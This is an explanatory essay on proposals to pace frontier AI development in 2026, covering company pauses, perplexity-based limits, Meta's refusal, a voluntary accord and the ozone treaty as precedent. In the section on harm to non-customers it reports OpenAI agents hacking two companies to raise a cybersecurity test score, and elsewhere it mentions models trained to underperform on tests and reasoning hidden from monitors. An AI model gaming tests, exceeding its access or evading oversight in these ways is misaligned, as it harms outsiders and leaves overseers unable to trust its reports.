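The chief executives of several rivals endorsed the essay, though Meta's did not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that an industry in that position should not be left to regulate itself. Part of his objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a slowdown that begins when one company is ahead may preserve its lead, as a freeze in place does. Anthropic was also more guarded with investors. In its filing for the share sale, it said the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

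### A six-week delay and a proposed law

Anthropic changed its timeline that autumn. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone and five principles for a law that would apply to everyone.

Anthropic's largest step was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). No safety incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.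 Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. By Amodei's figures, the main risk of acting alone comes from other American companies, which an American law could bind.

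His five principles for that law are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Under the speed limit, the most specific of these proposals, a company that trains a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

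The wait slows a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has assessed Anthropic from inside since October. It found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new model needs 120 days to help build its successor, and that this work can't begin until the wait is over.

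| Wait before the new model may help | Time per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 3.0 |
| 14 days (Anthropic's current rule) | 134 days | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 1.7 |

On these figures, Anthropic's own rule slows the loop by about a tenth, while the proposed law would slow it by a third or more. The real effects would be smaller, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. The wait would matter more as generations got shorter, since 14 days is a larger share of a 30-day cycle than of a 120-day one. That is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The exemption for safety work leaves some room for evasion, because research that makes a model easier to direct can also make it more useful.

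Critics of the proposed law disagree about its main weakness. thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they have enough force behind them. A company could write a risk report that complies with the law but reveals little, and thezvi thinks even Anthropic has written one document for the regulator and another for its real decisions. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, worries instead that the regulator would have too much power, that nobody would control its officials, and that leading companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules.

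### OpenAI's September pause and its call for common limits

In September 2026, OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Its president, Brockman, said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman said that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that they increasingly had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

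In the payoff table, OpenAI was the developer that held back while the other might be racing. Altman and Brockman concluded that the industry needs shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. They proposed limits on how far AI surpasses people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

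In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that a collective agreement might limit the growth in AI capability, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported. They didn't propose a way to measure that growth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

### What perplexity measures

A language model processes a text one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity shows how well it did this over a whole text. If the text has N tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i, then:

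log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e raised to the power of the log-perplexity

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, so the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

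Pachocki published scores on a set of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. He didn't state the base of the logarithm. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that he used the natural logarithm, which is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
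| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The scores changed slightly while the models' abilities changed enormously, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring is unlikely to keep up. Developers currently monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this becomes less reliable if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

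He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, stated in perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete improvement in monitoring that they must achieve before anyone exceeds that limit. The improvement might be a successor to today's methods of reading a model's reasoning. Once developers had made the improvement, they would set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cited a Reuters report that he also did not say how developers would measure the improvement in monitoring or who would verify it.

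### Could a shared score reassure rivals?

A perplexity limit would close one of the main gaps in a FLOP threshold, because better algorithms and data lower a model's perplexity even when computation stays the same. A METR employee quoted by thezvi preferred perplexity to computation for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, so a company could stop before crossing the limit.

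A common score would also let each company see how close its rivals were to the limit. A company that knows its rivals are still well short of the limit has less reason to rush. Because the limit would cap every company at the same level, companies that are behind could accept it more easily than a freeze that held each company where it was.

The most serious of the four weaknesses Pachocki admits is that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Models became far more capable when developers taught them to reason step by step, but this did not lower their perplexity. thezvi found little difference in OpenAI's published scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Any agreement would therefore need the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, which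 companies would also have to negotiate.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the first model gave the text a probability of 1/64. If another model gave the same text the same probability but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text no better. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which removes this effect by dividing by the length of the text in bytes. Companies would still need a common set of test data that none of them had trained on. Microsoft's score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft divides text the same way and OpenAI let it use the test data.

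The other two weaknesses affect where to put the limit. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, so a score can't show that a model is dangerous. And no one knows the lowest score that any model could reach, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will accompany larger gains in ability, so lowering the limit by the same amount could allow very different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

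Pachocki doesn't discuss cheating. A company under such a limit would want to report a lower score than its model could get, and it could report the score of an earlier version or train a model to do poorly on the shared test. To rule this out, an inspector would need access to the model and to the records of its training.

### Three forms of promise

The two companies' offers take three forms. A company can promise to slow down only if all the others do too. It can slow down now but keep the right to speed up again if a rival breaks away. Or it can slow down first and hope that others follow.

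| Form of promise | Example | What the company risks | What a holdout gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if all join | Common perplexity limits | Little, because it keeps going until the others agree | It prevents the limit from starting |
| Unless a rival breaks away | OpenAI's 2025 safety framework | Some lost ground before it notices the rival | It releases the others from their promises |
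| First, in the hope of imitation | Anthropic's six-week delay | The whole cost of the delay, if nobody follows | It gains ground for as long as the delay lasts |

The right to stop if a rival breaks away works like the clause in the payoff table, so it needs a way to detect the break quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to arrange even a modest form of mutual inspection. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies negotiated a deal to test each other's models and got as far as contracts before it fell through.

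A company that promises to hold back only if all others join can look responsible and may never have to keep its word, because it can rely on someone else to refuse. Amodei's position shows how hard it can be to tell what such a company would accept. He rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country joined. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects he would not.

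Defenders of the condition reply that stopping alone could make things worse. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, made this case with hypothetical numbers. If the chance of a good outcome were 80 per cent if Anthropic reached very powerful AI first, but only 60 per cent if anyone else did, Anthropic would lower everyone's chances by dropping out.

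The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others go faster. Let w be the chance that Anthropic gets there first if it continues, and let d be the number of percentage points by which its presence lowers the chance of a good outcome by speeding up the others. The chance of a good outcome is then 60 per cent if Anthropic stops and 60 + 20w − d per cent if it continues. If w is one half, continuing is better only if d is below ten. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but nobody has measured d, so the case for continuing depends on Anthropic's own estimate of it, and Anthropic has a stake in the answer.

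A better reply is for a company to specify which rivals have to join, what the limit is and who will check it. It will then have no excuse not to slow down once those rivals agree. OpenAI's proposal includes a possible measure for the limit but none of these details. Naming a few leading developers would also weaken a holdout's position, because a promise that requires every developer to join gives even the smallest a veto.

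A company that holds back first avoids this problem because it acts before anyone else agrees. Critics usually complain that outsiders can't check it. Another reader of the forum post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models, and would now spend the time and computing power on post-training as it would have done anyway. Inspectors could establish that no large pretraining run took place in December, but it would be harder for them to show that Anthropic would otherwise have started one, because only Anthropic knew its original schedule.

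The replies in that discussion are plausible but fairly weak. One reader thought an employee would expose a fake delay, and another thought Anthropic would not sacrifice the trust it has earned for so small a gain. A third pointed out that the company had also moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. An embedded evaluator who can read internal plans would be a better check, though according to thezvi, companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised.

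Amodei's case for going first is that rivals will follow, which he calls a race to the top. He tells people who choose Anthropic over another company because of a responsible practice to let the other company know, and he says that after a few people do this, the other company almost always becomes more interested in the practice. Events in the autumn of 2026 support him on openness. OpenAI took less than a day to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and Microsoft published a perplexity score soon after OpenAI did. Anthropic had not published its scores by the end of November, and thezvi thinks that securities rules may have prevented it from publishing them before 14 December, because it had just sold shares to the public.

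Companies show less sign of imitating each other when doing so would slow them down. OpenAI paused in September, before Anthropic's delay and after security problems of its own, so neither company clearly copied the other. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after its AI chief had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

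## Meta's refusal and the smaller developers' objections

Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI offered depended on other developers doing the same. In the summer and autumn of 2026, many people at those other developers publicly supported a slower pace. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not, because he thought each company could handle safety on its own. Several smaller developers objected because they feared that a slowdown would keep them behind permanently.

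### The July letter and the September endorsements

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

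This made the letter easy to sign, since even someone who doubted the danger could agree to prepare for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as companies. Altman told reporters, in remarks that Axios published, that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understated the danger. thezvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

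In an early count reproduced by thezvi and based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, including DeepMind. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and one of its vice-presidents of AI research also signed. SpaceXAI's employees were conspicuously missing from the signatories.

Other company leaders voiced support on 12 September, within nine hours of Amodei's essay on pacing. Berkowitz (2026) gives the sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. NPR also names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter, and notes that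 the supporters don't all agree on how to slow down.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Both companies then delayed some of their training. Google's series of Gemini 4 releases that autumn suggests that it didn't slow down, but only weakly, because a company finishes pretraining a model well before releasing it. To tell whether Google had slowed, an outsider would need the dates and sizes of its training runs since September. An outsider would need the same information about SpaceXAI, since Musk's three words didn't commit it to anything an inspector could check.

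A company that endorses the slowdown but keeps its old pace is also a free rider, and it can mislead its rivals more than one that openly refuses. Suppose a company has three rivals and thinks each will independently hold back with probability 0.9. The chance that all three do so is 0.73, well above the 0.5 needed in the payoff table when detection is fast. If one of them has endorsed the slowdown but is only 50 per cent likely to hold back, the chance falls to 0.41, and the company would lose by holding back without realising it.

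### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

Zuckerberg answered on 15 September in a post on X. According to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026), he argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself.

Zuckerberg (2026) argues that competition will favor alignment because people won't use an AI agent that doesn't do what they ask. He expects customers to choose models increasingly by how far they can trust them, and any laboratory that neglects alignment to fall behind. In his view, a company doesn't have to trade safety against commercial success, because alignment is becoming one of the capabilities it sells. Liability gives the company a second motive, since it may have to pay for the harm its models cause.

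He also says that a company can act on these motives without anyone's help. Meta held its Muse agent back for several months to make it safer and more secure, and ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) noted that it did so without first asking its rivals to do the same. He recommended that rivals follow Meta in working with independent evaluators and in committing most of their computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement.

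He repeated the refusal later that month in an interview with NBC News. He said that a company that sees a problem should take the time it needs internally, and that there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He also complained of "rhetoric that is filled with doom". In August, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), he had published an essay arguing that the power of advanced AI should be spread widely and not left to a few companies, institutions or governments. A pace set jointly by a few leading companies would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

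Zuckerberg is in effect disputing the payoff table, in which a developer does worst by holding back while its rival races. If customers reward care and courts punish carelessness strongly enough, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so developers don't need an agreement.

Some evidence supports him. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used Muse in its first six weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Touts AI Progress While Escalating Its Bet On The Market* (2026), so the delay does not seem to have ruined the product. OpenAI also slowed down alone in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that it paused one kind of post-training on models it meant to release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

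But OpenAI's leaders said that their next pause, in September, hurt the company competitively. The Muse delay is also a weak test, because Meta postponed a release, and a company can keep training larger models while it fixes a product. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but they never see the models that stay inside the company, where Amodei and Pachocki expect much of the danger to build up.

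### Harm to people who are not customers

The best reply to Zuckerberg is that a company may serve its customers perfectly and still endanger everyone else. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and Axios reports that they did it to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Neither company was harmed by using OpenAI's product. An AI that obeys its user can also hurt outsiders if the user wants it to, so customers may value the obedience that makes it dangerous.

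Zuckerberg's second motive, liability, is meant to account for harm to outsiders. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would treat that harm as its own cost. But no company can pay more than it is worth, and NDTV Profit put Meta's market value at nearly $1.8 trillion in October. If, for illustration, a hasty training run carried a 2 per cent chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion, the expected harm would be $2 trillion. Even if the courts worked perfectly, the most that Meta's owners could expect to lose would be 2 per cent of $1.8 trillion, or $36 billion. If haste brought them $50 billion in extra profit, they would expect to gain from it, while everyone else would expect to lose far more.

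The courts don't work perfectly, either. It may be unclear whether the developer of a model should pay or the person who wrote the prompts and built the agent around it, a question raised by a commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group. Payment can also come late. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms might do to children and teenagers. Meta would also have to limit teenagers' daily use, Reuters reports, so liability can change what a company does. But by then young people had been using the platforms for years, and $18 billion is less than a month of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

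Zuckerberg could answer that the chance of such a disaster is far below 2 per cent, and his optimism in the NBC interview suggests he thinks so. At 0.02 per cent, the expected harm in the example drops to $20 billion, less than the profit from haste. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is therefore about the size of the danger, although he states it as one about whether companies need to coordinate.

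Meta also has a commercial reason to refuse. In October it raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for 2026, making the range $135 billion to $145 billion. According to TV Shenja's *Zuckerberg zbulon planet e Metës për inteligjencën artificiale*, Zuckerberg said Meta would keep developing more powerful models, as well as smaller, more efficient ones. The total doesn't show that Meta is racing to train larger models, because some of the money will go on serving the billion or more users he hopes for. But his promise about computing power would allow it to do so. If 60 per cent of $140 billion went on serving users, $56 billion would be left for other purposes.

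### The accord that Meta signed

Two weeks after his post, Zuckerberg did join a common commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of control, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists:

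1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

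None of the layers limits the size, speed or timing of a training run. The signers did not set up a common auditor or agree on one testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it.

The accord also adopts Zuckerberg's principle. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's opening statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Two weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas. He had little to give up by signing, and he praised the accord as a significant step.

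All the leading American developers joined the accord because it asked for something that the most reluctant of them already accepted. An accord set this way can give up restraint that other developers would accept. For example, if six companies would accept delays of at most 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 months, an accord that all six would join could not require any delay, even though five of them would accept at least a month.

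| Delay required | Companies that accept | Total delay, in company-months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 1 month | 5 | 5 |
| 2 months | 4 | 8 |
| 3 months | 3 | 9 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1 | 6 |

If all six companies must join, none of them slows down. The largest total delay comes from a three-month delay that half of them refuse. But the table treats every company as equally important and assumes that each decides alone. If the three that refuse include the leader, or a company only two months behind it, a three-month delay may do little except change who is in front. The three that accepted may also withdraw once they see who stayed out.

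A weak agreement with every important member can still be a useful start. The signers promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that governments might later write the controls into law. An auditor who already has access to a company's training controls could check a training limit too, if the members ever adopted one. But a company can now cite its signature as proof that it has done enough.

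### Who gains from a freeze and who from a cap

The smaller developers worry that a stricter agreement would hurt competition. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, thinks the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model on the day it begins will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects that the trailing companies would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

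Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected more narrowly to "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown", which would favour laboratories that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company (unrelated to Pachocki's measure of the same name), said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. These companies also have an interest in the outcome, though their objections may still be right.

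Whether they are right depends on the form of the limit. Take a leader whose largest training run used 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower at 10²⁶, and suppose that without a limit each company's largest run grows fourfold a year. The follower then needs about 20 months to reach the leader's present size. (A company six months behind, as Bellamy thinks his institute is, would be short by only a factor of two at this rate.)

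| Rule | Leader after 20 months | Follower after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Freeze in place | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Level cap at 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

The leader's run is ten times the size of the follower's both without a limit and under the freeze. Without a limit, however, the follower can offer in 20 months what the leader offers now, and it may overtake the leader if the leader makes a mistake. The follower can neither match the leader's current offering nor overtake it during the freeze. Under the level cap, the follower catches up, at least in computation.

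Now suppose the two companies share a market worth 100. A race gives the leader 70 and the follower 30 on average, but has a chance r of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Neither limit carries that risk. These figures are also illustrative.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 70(1 − r) | 30(1 − r) |
| Freeze in place | 80 | 20 |
| Level cap | 50 | 50 |

The leader prefers the freeze to the race even if there is no danger, which is why people suspect leaders who propose a freeze. The follower accepts the freeze only if the level of danger, r, is above one third. With the level cap, the follower gains whatever the value of r, but the leader accepts only if r is above two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. A leader that has called for restraint may therefore become the holdout when it sees the terms.

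The two companies could strike a bargain. If r is 10 per cent, the race is worth 63 to the leader and 27 to the follower, so both gain from any limit that leaves them at least that much. The members could let the follower grow part of the way, or set the cap above the leader's present level. At 10²⁸ FLOP the leader would reach the cap in 20 months and the follower in 40, so the leader would keep its advantage for a while. But under the higher cap, both companies may build larger and possibly more dangerous models.

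A leader can also oppose a level cap on safety grounds. If models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP are already risky, a freeze leaves one company able to make them, while a level cap eventually leaves two. The objection is fair, but the leader could address it by agreeing to a cap below its own present level and giving up some of what it can already do.

In practice a level cap would favour the follower less than the example suggests. The leader would keep its customers, data and training methods, and it could improve its models without using more computation. If it kept 60 per cent of the market under the cap, it would accept the cap once r passed 14 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes something close to a level cap. It defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given territory. A cap on capability would also limit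 gains from better methods, so it would narrow the leader's advantage more than a cap on computation would, and the leader would lose more.

### What could move a company that refuses

Zuckerberg says that a company should stop when it sees a problem. The easiest thing to try with Meta is to ask him to publish in advance which test results would make it stop training, and to let an outside evaluator confirm those results. This would need no agreement with competitors and would carry little antitrust risk. If he declined, it would suggest that coordination was not his real objection.

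A statute would apply whether or not he agreed with it. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace development, and could set this up quickly. The obstacle is political. NPR describes Trump as the loudest opponent of a slowdown. Even so, the prospect of a harsh law can make a milder one attractive. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and Berkowitz suggests that companies may have backed safety in September to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. For the same reason, Meta might support a law it would otherwise fight.

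Smaller developers need different terms. A threshold that exempts them answers much of the lock-in objection. If a law applied only above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower in the example could grow for about 14 months before it met any limit, although companies just under the threshold would have a reason to understate their runs. Smaller developers also need to be able to read the rules, because a company can't tell whether a threshold exempts it if officials keep the threshold secret. In August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to discuss regulating frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy.

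A fixed end date would limit how long a freeze delays the follower. After a six-month freeze, the follower would reach the leader's present size in 26 months instead of 20, and could still hope to overtake the leader later. But the freeze might end before the safety work was finished, and companies would keep buying chips during the freeze, so the first training runs afterwards could be much larger. An end date also wouldn't address Meta's objection to being coordinated for any length of time.

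Customers could apply Zuckerberg's own theory by buying only from developers that keep to a limit. Businesses that pay for advanced models have some leverage. But Meta plans to give most people Muse free and earn commissions on what its agents buy, according to TV Shenja. Users of a free service can demand little about the company's training runs. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer outside the limit, but Meta had $64.6 billion of revenue in a single quarter and could probably bear many ordinary losses itself. Shareholders have little power over Meta either. In October it announced a new class of nonvoting shares, which it said would ensure that Zuckerberg continued to lead the company.

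That leaves the company's own staff, who are hard to replace. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum proposal, suggests that individual researchers pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading laboratory make the same pledge. They could take leave, refuse any work except safety research, or walk out. The proposed laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal leaves N and K to be set after a survey of what researchers would accept.

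A website would keep the names of the pledge's signers secret until enough people at every laboratory had signed. Until then it would show only the number of signers at each laboratory, under labels such as "Org. A". Nobody would have to stop work alone, just as an entry-into-force rule protects a state from being bound by a treaty before enough others have joined. The pledge could also restrain a company whose chief executive had refused to accept limits.

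The pledge's weak point is the requirement that every laboratory take part. If one in ten of the people in the early count of the July letter's signatories actually stopped work, that would be about 55 at Anthropic, 35 at OpenAI and 20 at Google. All three could meet a threshold (N) of 20 people per laboratory, but SpaceXAI, where the letter had found so little support, could keep the pledge from ever taking effect. Dropping the slowest laboratory from the condition would solve this problem, but that laboratory might use the time to catch up. About a month after Meta released its Muse Spark model, one commenter on the proposal estimated from a capability index that laboratories such as Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leaders. A year-long stoppage that left them out would put them ahead.

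Individual signers would take serious risks too. They could lose their jobs, and foreign employees on work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond dismissal. The organisers would also have to verify, without alerting the employer, that each signer worked at a leading laboratory, and the author has no real solution to that. Signing a letter that asks the government to develop tools involves none of these risks, so Zhao's signature in July is weak evidence that he or his colleagues at Meta would stop work.

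The pledge also depends on companies still needing their researchers. The same commenter suggested that progress might come to depend more on computing power and data than on the people using them. The author replied that laboratories still need their researchers, but that there may not be much time left for a walkout to have a major effect. The author is not in a position to organise the pledge and has offered it to anyone who is.

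## The ozone treaty: trade bans, delays and payments

Unlike the researchers' pledge, the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, did not need every major participant. It took effect without China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people. Both joined within five years. By then the members had used trade bans to penalize countries that stayed outside, given developing countries extra time to comply, and offered to pay for their switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals.

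The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, damage it wherever in the world they escape. A country that kept using them could therefore still benefit from other countries' cuts.

### Terms for members and outsiders

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987, text in "The World and Japan" Database) capped each member's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, at 80 per cent of that level from July 1993, and at 50 per cent from July 1998. Because the limits were proportional to past use, the members that had used the most CFCs could continue to use the most.

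The treaty could enter into force only after at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it, and they had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. This meant that no country had to make cuts until the countries responsible for most of the world's consumption were bound by the same limits. Enough parties ratified in time for the treaty to start as planned on 1 January 1989.

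Article 4 restricted trade with countries that had not joined the treaty. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from those countries. Members also planned to ban imports of goods containing the chemicals, and to study whether they could ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. A country could avoid these import bans without joining if it met the treaty's limits and reported its data.

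For exports, the treaty relied largely on an accounting rule. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-member would be counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 70, so it could supply non-members only by supplying less at home. Developing-country members were banned from such exports from the same date, and in 1990 the members agreed to extend the ban to all members.

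Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay every cut by ten years, as long as they stayed below that limit. For a country of a billion people, the limit came to 300,000 tonnes a year. Other countries that joined late had to meet all the obligations already in force immediately, so they could not get an easier schedule by waiting.

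### Why a trade ban needs a threshold

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the two rules support each other. Ten identical countries trade with one another, and each gains 1 from every trading partner. Cutting CFCs costs a country 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A trade ban stops trade between members and outsiders. The table shows what one country gets.

| Others that have joined | Stays out, free trade | Joins, free trade | Stays out, trade ban | Joins, trade ban |
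|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 17 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| 9 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 15 |

With free trade, a country is always better off by 3 if it stays out. With the ban, a country does better by joining once seven others have, but the first few members would lose most of their trade, so no country may want to go first. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly find in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game, much like the stag hunt between AI developers.

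A rule that the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have joined solves the problem of going first. With no treaty, each country gets 9 from trade. When the eighth country joins, each member gets 11, while the two countries still outside get 9 and would get more by joining.

Payments can help bring in a country with unusually high costs. If cutting CFCs cost one country 12 instead of 4, it would get 7 by joining the other nine and 9 by staying out, so it would refuse to join despite the trade ban. But each of the nine would gain 2 if it joined, half from the extra protection and half from renewed trade. Together they could pay it 3 and still be much better off. However, any country may then claim to have high costs.

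### China and India ask for money

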